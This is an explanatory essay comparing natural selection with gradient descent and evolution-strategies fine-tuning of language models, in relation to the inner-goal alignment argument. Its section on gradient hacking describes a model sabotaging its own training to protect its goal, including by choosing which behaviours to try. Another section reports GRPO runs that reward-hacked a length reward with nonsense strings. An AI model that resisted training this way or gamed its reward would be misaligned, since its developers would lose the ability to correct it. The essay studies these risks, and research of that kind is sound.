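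For example, suppose the genome has two numbers, and the score rises by 3 per unit of the first and 4 per unit of the second. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that there are only four possible mutations, all equally likely, and that the mutant wins with probability 0.5 plus its advantage in score.

| Mutation | Change in score | Chance of winning | Share of successful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
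| First number +0.01 | +0.03 | 0.53 | 0.265 |
| First number −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.47 | 0.235 |
| Second number +0.01 | +0.04 | 0.54 | 0.270 |
| Second number −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.46 | 0.230 |

The average step changes the first number by 0.01 × (0.265 − 0.235) = 0.0003 and the second by 0.01 × (0.270 − 0.230) = 0.0004. These changes are in the ratio 3 to 4, the same ratio as the slopes. But no single step points in that direction, and the average step is only a twentieth as long as an actual step.

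### Mutating the weights of a network

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a similar result for neural networks. Their procedure adds a random number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every weight at once. If the loss does not rise, the mutation stays. If the loss rises by ΔU, the mutation stays with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means a stricter rule. For very small σ, each attempted mutation changes the weights by

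average change = −(βσ²/2) × gradient of the loss

plus Gaussian noise. This is plain gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. If the rule is so strict that no harmful mutation ever stays, the formula becomes

average change = −(σ/√(2π)) × gradient of the loss ÷ length of the gradient

The network still moves downhill, but its average speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the strict rule on a 90-weight network learning a sine wave. Individual runs fluctuated around gradient descent's path, and the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, averaging 100 runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. Under a more tolerant rule, single runs looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 still roughly matched it.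 The match failed when mutations were too large, though somewhat oversized mutations could still train a network.

Under the strict rule, the formulas imply that one attempted mutation moves the larger network about 0.4σ downhill on average, along with a random movement of about 61σ. The random movements partly cancel over many attempts, but the computing this requires grows with the size of the network.

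The average over runs follows the gradient only while the runs stay close enough together that the slope is roughly the same for all of them. If they reach a ridge and some go down each side, averaging their weights may give a network that no run produced. This matters for predicting goals because a developer deploys one network and humans have had one evolutionary history.

Grimmer considers the theorem sound but "scientifically inert" for evolutionary biologists, because its rule for accepting mutations comes from physics. Other proofs start from biology. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) uses a model from population genetics in which each mutation spreads or disappears before the next arises. It proves that the best of many small random mutations approaches a step of gradient descent as the number of mutations tried grows. *Convergence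 of population processes with small and frequent mutations* (2023) proves that the dominant trait in a large asexual population with frequent mutations follows a fitness gradient, provided the effects of mutations are small but not too small.

### Objections to calling this gradient descent

Critics of the one-parent model argue that it is too unlike both biology and ordinary training to count as an equivalence. Each parent ends up with exactly one successor, so no type leaves more descendants than another. One reply is to treat the copy and the mutant as two types in a population, with W as the chance that the mutant type takes over. This works if mutations are rare enough to compete one at a time, which Kucharavy and colleagues assume.

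A second objection concerns step size. Plain gradient descent multiplies the slope by a fixed number, but in the one-parent model that number may vary with the slope, depending on the shape of W. In the formulas of Whitelam and colleagues, the multiplier is fixed under the tolerant rule but not under the strict one. If W rises smoothly through the point where the two scores are equal, it is almost a straight line over the range that tiny mutations cover, so the multiplier is fixed. The objection therefore refutes a claim about every form of selection, but not a claim limited to these smooth forms.

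The objection about noise is harder to answer. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of training, estimates the slope from a small random batch of data. Suppose that two weights have no effect on the loss over the whole dataset, but that each example pushes both up or both down. A batch will then move the two weights together. In the one-parent model, they would move independently, because selection depends only on the overall score, which neither weight affects. Defenders reply that real environments vary too, and a harsh winter can favour two traits at once just as a batch can push two weights. Grimmer's derivation supports this reply, because it lets the fitness function change from one generation to the next, and with this variation the population's average follows a form of stochastic gradient ascent.

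Critics also say that the main result was inevitable. Mutations in the model have no preferred direction, and only the slope of F distinguishes one direction from another. Any method that makes small random changes and favors those that score better would therefore follow the gradient on average. The critics are right, so the proofs are weak evidence that evolution and training share anything more specific than local search. Defenders of the usual analogy consider differences in step size and noise unimportant to it, since engineers already vary both. But engineers vary them because different methods find different solutions, and the inner-goal argument is about which solution training finds.

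### What the assumptions leave out

The one-parent proof makes six simplifying assumptions, and real biology departs from all of them. Some of the departures resemble methods in machine learning.

| Assumption | Real biology | Nearest match in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| The fitness function is fixed | Fitness depends on rivals, other species and the climate | Self-play, where a system trains against copies of itself |
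| The genome is continuous | DNA is a string of separate letters | Networks with all-or-nothing parts, which plain gradient descent cannot train |
| Mutations are symmetric | Some changes arise more often than others | Penalties on the weights, which pull each step away from the slope of the main loss |
| Mutations are tiny | Mutations range from one letter to whole chromosomes | Large training steps |
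| There is one parent at a time | Many variants compete at once | Population-based training, which copies stronger networks over weaker ones |
| Genes do not mix | Sex mixes genes, and bacteria exchange them | None in ordinary training |

The first assumption matters most for how evolution proceeds. When daughters are scarce, a gene that makes parents produce more of them spreads until daughters are no longer scarce. Neither sex is better in general, so selection settles on a mixture. Self-play is similar, because a strategy that beats the current opponent may lose once that opponent adapts. Pretraining on a fixed body of text fits the assumption much better than natural selection does, since the correct next word does not depend on what other networks predict.

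Other departures from the assumptions change the direction of evolution or slow it. If the fitter offspring always won in the example with four mutations, only the two upward mutations would succeed, each half of the time. The average step would then be 0.005 in both numbers, although the slopes are 3 and 4. This strict rule recovers the gradient only if mutations occur in every direction. Paul (2023) found in *The canonical equation of adaptive dynamics in individual-based models* that a population with several traits evolves more slowly when mutations are confined to a grid of possible trait values.

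Relaxing the last two assumptions together can restore the result. If genes mix thoroughly, many mutations can spread at once, and each takes over or disappears according to its own effect on fitness. The step is then the sum of the mutations that took over, and its average again points up the gradient. This requires a fixed fitness function, mutations too small to affect one another's chances of taking over, and a population that never splits into species.

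### Speciation and sex

A population can split even while it follows a gradient. Suppose finches with medium beaks all compete for medium seeds. A finch with a slightly larger or smaller beak then has less competition, so selection favours both extremes. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) describes how such branching points arise when selection first draws the population towards a trait value and then favours departures from it. An equation for a single average trait cannot describe the two branches. *From stochastic, individual-based models to the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics* (2015) explains that the usual derivation of such an equation rules out branching by assuming that two different traits cannot coexist.

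Ordinary training updates one network, which cannot split into two species. Separate training runs may reach different solutions, but they do not compete for food or make one another's strategies less rewarding. This difference does little to weaken either argument from evolution, because both concern what happened within the lineage that led to humans, and neither depends on that lineage having split from others.

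Sex changes what selection can favour within a lineage. Mating breaks up combinations of genes, so a gene that helps only alongside one other gene will often be separated from it in the next generation. A gene that helps alongside many different genes does better. Gradient descent instead measures the effect of each weight with all the other weights at their current values, and it carries the whole combination forward to the next step. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, also favours parts that work in many different combinations, but it does not combine two parent networks. The proofs are therefore a better guide to asexual evolution than to the evolution of sexually reproducing animals such as humans.

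### Selfish genetic elements and gradient hacking

Sex also allows a gene to spread while harming the animal that carries it. The PLOS Genetics review *Selfish genetic elements* defines these elements as DNA segments that enhance their own transmission at the expense of other genes in the genome. A parent normally passes each of its two versions of a gene to half of its offspring. In fruit flies, Segregation Distorter exceeds that share by killing sperm that carry a vulnerable rival chromosome. Other selfish elements, called transposable elements, copy themselves to new places in the genome and make up 30 to 80 percent of it in many animals and plants.

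Suppose, with invented numbers, that an element reaches 90 percent of its carriers' offspring but reduces the number of offspring by 20 percent. While the element is rare in a sexual population, almost every carrier has one copy, and the number of copies grows by a factor of 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 each generation. An asexual carrier passes its whole genome to every offspring, so the element cannot be transmitted more often than its rivals, and its numbers fall by 20 percent per generation relative to lineages without it. The review therefore gives the rule that selfish elements need sex and outbreeding to spread.

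Some writers compare these elements to gradient hacking. Hubinger's post *Gradient hacking* uses the term for a model that has its own inner goal and deliberately acts to steer how gradient descent changes it. The model might, for example, check whether its goal has changed and perform very badly if it has. Small changes to the goal would then raise the loss, so training would leave the goal unchanged. In both cases, part of a system survives without serving the purpose for which the whole system is selected.

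The mechanisms differ, though. A selfish element spreads because it gets copied more often than its rivals in the same genome. A network's weights don't compete to be copied, because they all pass together from one training step to the next, like the genome of an asexual lineage, where selfish elements do poorly. Gradient hacking in Hubinger's sense also requires a model that understands its own training, while a selfish element spreads without any plan. Selfish elements show that selection can preserve parts that harm the whole, but they give almost no reason to expect gradient hacking.

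Gradient hacking also faces a direct obstacle, because gradient descent changes the model's goal, the check that protects the goal and the connections between them at the same time. It uses only the slope at the current weights, so a penalty that begins beyond some threshold has no effect until training crosses it. A gradual penalty would affect the slope, but training could then reduce the loss by weakening the check. In a comment below Hubinger's post, one researcher describes trying to build a simple case by training a network to misread one handwritten digit as another and to have zero gradient on those digits, in the hope that the error would survive later training. Training on correct labels still removed the error. The researcher had not tried very hard, and the network was not an agent with a goal, so this is modest evidence.

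The obstacle is weaker where gradients do not reach part of a network or where the model influences its own training data. Plain policy gradient barely alters rare behaviours, so a model that understood this could protect a goal by choosing which behaviours to try. This possibility follows from how reinforcement learning works and does not depend on genetics.

### What the average direction implies about inner goals

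The proofs weaken a common reply to the inner-goal argument, that evolution gave humans unintended goals because it relied on random mutation, whereas gradient descent computes the right change for every weight. If small mutations to a network's weights produce the same average change as gradient descent, random mutation alone cannot explain why the two processes would produce different goals. The explanation would have to involve something the proofs don't cover, such as the size of real mutations, the number of trials, the role of the genome or the choice of objective.

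The proofs show that mutation and selection move a system in the same average direction as gradient descent when both methods start from the same place and use the same scores. Human ancestors and language models are different systems with different starting points and different scores, so the proofs do not show that AI training will repeat the human outcome. The theorem would hold equally well for a score that led to exactly the goal its designer intended.

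The average direction also doesn't distinguish between two goals that score equally well, because the gradient between them is zero. Grimmer gives the example of a maze whose corridors all have the same fitness. Mutation spreads a population along the corridors until some of its members find the exit, but a lineage that followed only the gradient would never leave its starting point. In the same way, mutation could carry a network from pursuing doors to pursuing red things if every step between the two earned the same score. Gradient descent makes no such moves at zero loss. Under the tolerant rule of Whitelam and colleagues, a network that mutates for long enough visits every setting of its weights with a frequency that depends only on the loss. If two goals score equally well, the network would spend more time with the one that more settings produce.

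Finally, the proofs are about whatever the process mutates or adjusts. In an animal, that is the genome, not the brain, where the animal's goals are.

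## Credit assignment: language models trained by selection and by gradients

Mutation and selection can move a system in the same direction as gradient descent on average, but that average may take an enormous number of trials to emerge. The cause is credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a system caused a good or bad result. Backpropagation computes a derivative for every weight, while selection produces only one score per variant, which reflects every way the variant differs from its rivals. Since 2025, researchers have fine-tuned the same language models with both methods, which shows some of the practical effects of this difference.

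### One derivative per weight, one score per variant

An engineer could find the slope for one weight without backpropagation by raising it slightly, running the network again and recording how the loss changes. Repeating this for every weight in a network with 4 billion weights would take 4 billion extra runs. Backpropagation obtains all the slopes from one forward run and one backward pass. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) estimate in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward run, so finding all the slopes takes about as much computation as three forward runs.

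Selection provides much less detail. Suppose that a mutant differs from its parent in 1,000 places and leaves 2 percent more descendants. The cause could be one helpful change and 999 neutral ones, or 600 helpful changes and 400 harmful ones. Nobody could tell which from that mutant's success alone.

A population can separate them statistically if mating puts each gene into many combinations. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, argues that natural selection and backpropagation both assign credit by the chain rule, which traces how a change in one component passes through a system to the outcome. Backpropagation applies the rule to the layers of a network. Natural selection, in Frank's phrase, works by "implicitly back propagating reproductive success" to particular genes. Frank starts from the geneticist Ronald Fisher, who predicted each individual's fitness from its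 genes:

fitness = constant + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + remainder

Here xᵢ is 1 if the individual carries a particular version of gene i and 0 otherwise. The number bᵢ, which Fisher called the average effect, is how much that version adds to fitness while the other genes stay the same. Frank compares bᵢ to the slope that gradient descent uses for each weight.

Suppose half of a population carries version A of one gene, half carries version B of another, and the two occur independently. Individuals with A have a relative fitness of 1.05 and those without it 0.95, while B has no effect. After one generation, A's share has grown from 50 to 52.5 percent and B's is still 50. But if every individual with A also had B, B's share would grow to 52.5 percent too, which biologists call hitchhiking. Backpropagation avoids this for individual weights because it calculates each weight's derivative with the other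 weights held fixed and doesn't need to observe them in other combinations.

Frank compares the logic of attribution, not the number of trials, so the comparison allows for a vast difference in efficiency. Frank also points out that interactions between components make attribution harder in both processes. A gene that helps only alongside another gene has a misleading average effect, and the slope at the current weights may be a poor guide to a large step.

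In the comments on *Optimisation*, a forum post that classes gradient descent as a form of selection, one reader objects that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no rejection and no competition. Another replies that it selects among all the possible small steps. The reply is fair as a description, but gradient descent compares those steps in a single calculation that takes about as much computation as three runs of the network, while in nature each trial requires an animal to live or die.

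### How many bits selection can supply

Information theory gives a rough limit on how much information natural selection can accumulate per generation. A choice between two equally likely options provides one bit. If half of all offspring survive to breed, each survivor provides at most one bit about which genes are good, or at most three bits if only one in eight survives. An asexual lineage in which half the offspring survive can therefore accumulate about one bit per generation at best.

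Mating raises the limit because it combines the genes of many survivors. Suppose a large, idealized population has 10,000 genes, each with a good and a bad version that start out equally common. Every good version adds the same amount to fitness, mating mixes the genes thoroughly, and only the best half of each generation breeds. At first, an individual has 5,000 good versions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Breeding from the best half raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 good versions. If selection continues this way, the good versions take over at all 10,000 genes in about 200 generations, or 50 bits per generation. Real populations do worse because luck decides many deaths and genes interact.

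This slow rate also matters to the capability-jump argument. A child who learned one useful bit per waking minute would learn about 350,000 bits a year, thousands of times more than selection adds to the genome in a generation. A learner produced by natural selection can therefore easily outpace the process that produced it. Gradient descent isn't limited to this slow rate, because it changes the learner's own weights at every step.

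The 4 billion slopes that gradient descent computes at each step combine the information in a batch of training data with the exact structure of the network, which determines how each weight affects each output. They therefore should not be counted as 4 billion facts. Backpropagation can use the network's structure in this way, unlike natural selection. The amount of information in the data depends on the stage of training.

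### The difference at each stage of training

Gradient descent has its largest advantage over selection in pretraining, where every token of text is a separate target. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one target can supply up to about 17 bits of information, but it usually supplies far less because much of the text is predictable. A 1,000-token passage gives 1,000 separate corrections, and backpropagation traces each one to every weight that contributed to the error.

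Reinforcement learning often gives only one reward for a whole answer. The widely used method GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model write several answers to the same prompt, then measures how many standard deviations each answer's reward is above or below the group's average. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO applies that number to every token in the answer. Backpropagation still calculates exactly how each weight affected the probability of each token, but the gradient does not show which tokens earned the reward.

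Suppose a model writes eight answers to an arithmetic problem and two are correct. Each correct answer gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Some of the answers include a pointless remark. If the remark appears in one correct answer and three wrong ones, the scores of those answers add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about zero, so training leaves the remark roughly as common as before. If it happens to appear in both correct answers and two wrong ones, the scores add up to +2.3, and training makes the remark more common even though it did nothing to make the answers correct. The remark has hitchhiked on the correct answers, as version B did on version A. The coincidence would become apparent only with a larger sample.

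This kind of reinforcement learning therefore assigns credit statistically from rewards to tokens, as in natural selection, and then exactly from tokens to weights, as in pretraining.

| Process | What receives a score | How finely the process assigns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Each token | To each weight, for each token |
| Reinforcement learning with one reward per answer | Each answer | To each weight, but with the same credit for every token |
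| Evolution strategies | Each altered copy of the model | To all of a copy's random changes together |
| Natural selection | Each individual's lifetime of reproduction | To the whole genome, except where mating separates genes |

Developers can narrow the gap between scoring a whole answer and crediting its individual tokens by scoring the answer's intermediate steps. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, write that it is difficult to credit tokens correctly and note some evidence that doing so may not help.

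### Thirty random changes to 4 billion weights

Evolution strategies (ES) are the closest thing to selection that researchers have applied to every weight of a large language model. The method has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the model and add a small random number to every weight of each copy.
2. Score the answers that each copy gives.
3. Express each score as the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds or falls short of the average.
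4. Multiply each copy's random changes by this number, average the results over all the copies, and move the original model by α times that average.

In symbols, with εᵢ for the list of random numbers behind copy i and Zᵢ for its standardized score:

new weights = old weights + α × average of (Zᵢ × εᵢ)

Qiu and colleagues used only 30 copies per step. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more for networks with millions of weights or fewer.

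A short calculation shows how weak the guidance from 30 copies is. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, split each step into a part along the true gradient and a part at right angles to it. If the scores depend only on the slope, the part along the gradient has an average length of α. The random changes also point in all the other directions, of which there are about as many as there are weights, d. Averaging over N copies makes these sideways movements partly cancel and leaves a length of about α√(d/N). The cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient, which would be 1 if they coincided and 0 if they were at right angles, is therefore about

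√(N/d) = √(30 / (4 × 10⁹)) ≈ 0.00009

The ES step is within 0.005 degrees of a right angle to the gradient. For a model with 7 billion weights, Dailey and colleagues calculate that ES moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit of progress. Getting a cosine of 0.5 between the step and the gradient in the 4-billion-weight model would require more than a billion copies per step, and random variation in the scores would raise that number.

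ES still improves these models because most directions in a pretrained model barely affect the score. A long sideways movement therefore does little damage, and the small movement along the gradient adds up over hundreds of steps. In a Sudoku task, Dailey and colleagues found that the improvement per step levelled off at about 30 copies, although adding more copies kept shortening the steps. Ba and colleagues found that larger models need fewer copies. With 16 copies, models of 1.5 and 3 billion weights reached nearly the same reward as with 64, while a model of 0.5 billion weights fell clearly short.

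Dailey and colleagues also found that ES can improve a model even when every altered copy is worse than the original. While they trained a 7-billion-weight model on Sudoku, the share of copies that beat the original fell to nearly zero, but the original kept improving. Random changes of the size they used harm every copy by a similar amount. The remaining differences between copies show which directions are better, and the average in the fourth step moves the model towards the better copies and away from the worse ones. Smaller random changes produced some copies that beat the original but led to slower progress, because noise in the scores hid the differences between copies.

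Natural selection cannot do this, because no animal inherits the opposite of a harmful mutation. If every mutant is worse than its parent, the best possible result is an unchanged copy of the parent. When Dailey and colleagues moved the model towards only the best of the 30 copies, with a step of the usual length, it still improved, but did worse than with the full average. ES therefore assigns credit more efficiently than natural selection, so an experiment comparing ES with gradients probably understates the gap between evolution and training.

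The reward supplies similar amounts of information to both methods. In the experiments of Hoy and colleagues, each GRPO step used about 504 answers, which give at most 504 bits if the reward only marks each answer right or wrong. Each ES step used 30 copies of the model that answered 200 prompts each, but ES reduces each copy's results to a single score from 0 to 200, which gives at most about 230 bits in all. GRPO finds a far more accurate direction mainly because backpropagation uses the network's structure to compute it, while ES estimates it from random changes to the weights.

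### Accuracy and reward hacking

Exact derivatives don't seem to be essential to learning from rewards. Qiu and colleagues found that ES did better than GRPO on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven models, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points and GRPO by 21, with the same number of training evaluations. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.1 to 14.4 percent under ES but only to 0.5 percent under GRPO. The researchers tuned GRPO's settings separately for each model but used the same ES settings for all of them.

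Later results make that advantage look less general. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, 2026) repeated the comparison on two of the same models and found that GRPO performed better on Countdown with both. Hoy and colleagues found that the two methods performed nearly equally on a newer model.

| Model | Study | GRPO accuracy on Countdown (%) | ES accuracy on Countdown (%) |
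|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | Hoy and colleagues | 74.5 | 75.1 |

Two research groups report accuracies for GRPO on the same Qwen2.5 model that differ by more than 40 points, which is larger than any difference between the methods. Abdi and colleagues suggest that software, settings or scoring may explain the disagreement. These results still show that ES can teach a pretrained model a narrow task about as well as GRPO. However, Hoy and colleagues estimate that their 100-step ES runs used 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO, and that their 300-step runs, which scored higher on all four of their tasks,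 used 11 times as much.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the two methods find the same way to earn a reward. They trained a 7-billion-weight model to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for a request to name a primary colour. Some GRPO runs hacked this reward, earning it in an unintended way by producing short strings of nonsense symbols. This happened when the penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs was zero or small, and a larger penalty prevented it. ES had no such penalty and never produced the nonsense, although it earned similar rewards.

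The researchers offer two explanations. First, GRPO samples each token according to its probability, so it can produce a nonsense symbol by chance and then reinforce it, whereas the copies in ES always choose their most probable token. Second, ES favours weights that still score well after random changes, so it would select against a hack that works only at very particular weights. The experiment used one model, one reward and four runs per setting, so the result may not extend to other tasks.

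In this case, exact credit did not bring the gradient method closer to what the researchers wanted. But this reward hacking differs from the failure in the inner-goal argument because the fault was in the reward itself. The reward did not depend on whether an answer was correct, so a model that produced nonsense of the right length was doing exactly what the reward specified. The experiment is relevant to inner goals mainly because two methods given the same reward produced different behaviour, so we cannot tell from accuracy or reward alone what a method has taught a model.

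### Random drift in the weights

The two methods also change the weights very differently. After 100 ES steps on Countdown, Hoy and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between the 4-billion-weight model's current and starting weights. The distance was 87.28 under ES and 1.00 under GRPO. ES changed almost every weight, while GRPO left 88 percent of them nearly unchanged. The two changes were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.0001.

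A random walk accounts for almost all of the distance that ES covers. If the reward had no influence, each step would add random changes to all d weights, and averaging over N copies would shrink them. After T steps, the expected distance would be √(α²dT/N). In these experiments α was 0.00075, d about 4 billion, T 100 and N 30, so

√(0.00075² × 4 × 10⁹ × 100 / 30) = √7,500 ≈ 87

Hoy and colleagues then trained the model on three more tasks for 100 steps each. The formula predicts distances of 122, 150 and 173, and the researchers measured 123, 150 and 173. The formula does not include the reward, so a model trained on meaningless scores would have moved about as far. GRPO's movement levelled off within about 50 steps.

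This random walk closely resembles genetic drift, the change in gene frequencies caused by chance differences in which individuals leave descendants. Suppose a gene has two equally good versions, each making up half of the copies in a population of 1,000 animals. Chance typically shifts the first version's share by about 1 percentage point in one generation and by about 11 points over 100 generations. In a population of 100,000, the typical shift over 100 generations is only about 1 point. In both genetic drift and the random walk, the square of the typical change grows in proportion to the number of steps and shrinks in proportion to the population. Hoy and colleagues note that the evolution of an influenza virus also looks like a random walk in many dimensions.

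The parallel is imperfect because the share of a gene version can't go below 0 or above 100 percent, while a network's weights have no such limits. Genetic drift therefore eventually stops, when one version has replaced the other. An engineer can also reduce the drift in ES by choosing a smaller α or more copies.

The ES and GRPO models are connected despite the distance between their weights. Hoy and colleagues averaged the two models' weights in different proportions, and none of the resulting models had a sharp drop in accuracy. If a region of poor performance separated the two solutions, these intermediate models should have failed. More likely, both methods made a similar small improvement on the task, and ES also moved the weights a long way in directions that don't affect performance on it.

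Two results suggest that ES and GRPO may have reached similar accuracy in partly different ways. Hoy and colleagues gradually moved the original model in the direction each method had changed it. Accuracy rose quickly in the GRPO direction and then fell once they passed the trained model, but it rose slowly in the ES direction. Ba and colleagues found that, in two models, ES made its largest changes mainly in the parts that rescale signals or route information between tokens, while GRPO made its largest changes in the layers that turn tokens into signals or signals back into tokens.

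### Forgetting and the range of answers

Drift in directions that have no effect on Countdown can still matter, because those directions may affect a model's general knowledge or its other behavior. Researchers disagree about how much damage this drift causes.

Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell to about 10 percent below its best level under ES, and kept falling after progress on Countdown had stopped. It held steady under GRPO. They attributed the drop to ES moving the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did. Hoy and colleagues found a smaller and more mixed effect after training on four tasks in a row. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent under ES and rose to 78.3 percent under GRPO, but scores on a test of instruction-following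 improved under ES and declined under GRPO.

Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, dispute the word "forgetting". In one of their runs, accuracy on HellaSwag fell by 8 points over 300 steps, then returned to its original level, which suggests that the ability had drifted rather than been erased. But accuracy did not reliably recover. Across three runs, the final score was 8.2 points lower on average, with a standard deviation of 9.0. They also found a task on which GRPO caused considerable forgetting, so the problem is not unique to evolution strategies.

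Their strongest evidence comes from varying the number of copies. If drift causes the loss of accuracy on other tasks, more copies should reduce it, just as genetic drift is weaker in a larger population. Average accuracy on those tasks fell by 5.2 points with 30 copies and by 0.6 with 128, and rose by 0.3 with 256. Pulling the weights back towards their original values after each step reduced the loss to about 1 point with only 30 copies. Even with 256 copies, ES moved the weights more than ten times as far as GRPO, so distance alone does not explain forgetting.

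Ba and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on four other models. ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, yet performance on tasks outside the training data generally held up. Resetting most of the smaller weight changes to zero did not noticeably reduce accuracy on the trained task. They attribute the catastrophic forgetting found earlier to overfitting on a small training set. Schweighofer and colleagues also trained on only 200 examples and saw little forgetting on some tasks, so a small training set cannot be the whole explanation.

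Ba and colleagues found a clearer difference in the range of answers a model can produce. They compared the chance that a single answer is correct with the chance that at least one of 32 is. The results below are for a Llama model with 3 billion weights, averaged over six tests.

| Method | One answer correct (%) | At least one of 32 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.1 | 78.6 |
| GRPO | 47.1 | 77.0 |
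| ES | 45.9 | 80.4 |

GRPO improved the model's usual answer but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve with many attempts. ES improved the usual answer less but kept more alternatives available. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports the same pattern. But on the largest model Ba and colleagues tested, ES barely changed either measure.

GRPO's narrowing fits the earlier result that policy gradients favour already common behaviours and strengthen rare ones slowly. A method that preserves rare answers may therefore give developers more answers to reinforce if they have to correct a faulty reward.

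### From accuracy to goals

These experiments isolate credit assignment, but they differ from natural selection in other ways. People set every reward, and ES changes the weights directly, without a genome. ES also started with models that gradient descent had pretrained, so they already had abilities and tendencies that selection had not produced. None of these language-model experiments covers pretraining, where exact credit assignment helps most.

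The measurements also reveal little about inner goals. Two models that behave identically in these tests but have different goals would have the same accuracy, distance in the weights and performance on old tasks. Qiu, Abdi, Hoy, Schweighofer, Ba, Dailey and their colleagues did not compare how goals generalize under the two methods, and Schweighofer and colleagues explicitly leave effects on alignment and safety to later research.

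A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could start with one model and a task in which the intended goal and a proxy always earn the same reward, like the doors and red objects in Hubinger and colleagues' maze. They could train many copies with ES and many with GRPO, then test them all in situations where the two goals require different actions. If poor credit assignment explains why evolution gave humans goals other than fitness, the ES models should follow the proxy more often. If both groups follow it equally often, something else probably explains the human case. The ES models might also differ more from one another than the GRPO models do, because drift moves them randomly in directions that the reward does not control.

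Exact credit should weaken the inner-goal argument in one way. In natural selection, random drift outweighs small differences in fitness. As a rule of thumb, this happens when a gene changes fitness by less than 1 divided by twice the population size, which is 1 in 20,000 for a population of 10,000. An ancestral drive that reduced its carriers' fitness by slightly less than this could have persisted indefinitely. Gradient descent on a large batch of data can respond to much smaller differences in the loss at every step, so it should be better at removing a goal that performs slightly worse in training. This sensitivity doesn't help when the unintended goal performs equally well, and it works against the developer when the unintended goal performs better.

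## The genome as a narrow code for a brain that learns

Natural selection changes a brain only by changing the genome it grows from, and the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Neuroscientists call this limit the genomic bottleneck. Gradient descent has no such limit, because it changes a network's connections directly. In the debate over the inner-goal argument, optimists use this difference to explain why humans don't want genetic fitness, and they see no similar obstacle in AI training. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to explain why humans are often sincerely kind, and they doubt that AI systems will be.

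### How small the genome is

The human genome contains about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four chemical letters and so holds two bits, which makes about 750 megabytes in all. Much of this is repetitive DNA. A language model with 4 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 8 gigabytes, more than ten times as much as the genome.

The brain is larger still. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that a list of the connections in the human cortex, which has about 10 billion neurons, would require at least 10¹⁵ bits. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose that each neuron connects to 3,000 others. Picking out one neuron among 10 billion takes about 33 bits, so the list needs

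10¹⁰ × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 170,000 times what the genome can hold. Small animals don't face the same limit. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table showing which neuron connects to which needs one bit for each of 302² pairs, or about 91,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits.

A human genome therefore has to supply rules for growing a brain. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size, and other rules match neurons by the chemical markers on their surfaces. Experience then adjusts the connections. A mutation that alters a rule may change connections all over the brain, whereas gradient descent can adjust each connection separately. Gradient descent also keeps what the network has learned, while what an animal learns doesn't alter the genes it passes on.

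### Two ways to map evolution onto AI training

Hubinger and colleagues match the genome to a network's weights, because these are what the optimizers change. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Steven Byrnes instead matches the genome to the code that engineers write to build and train a network. This code sets the architecture, the reward function and the hyperparameters (settings such as the step size). He matches learning during a lifetime to training. Pope uses the same two levels in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, with evolution as a slow outer optimizer and human learning as a fast inner one.

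| In nature | Genome as weights | Genome as code |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers |
| The genome | The weights | Architecture, hyperparameters and reward function |
| Learning during a lifetime | Whatever the model learns after training | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the model behaves in use | How the trained model behaves |

Byrnes argues partly from the history of engineering. People who wanted to build flying machines studied wings and aerodynamics rather than breeding simulated birds for thousands of generations. People also invented all the well-known learning algorithms. Automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as a program that recognizes trucks in photographs. It is less suited to finding learning algorithms, which take a lot of compute to run but are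 based on a few simple principles. Byrnes therefore expects people to design the learning algorithm behind any future general intelligence and leave only the learned content to automated search.

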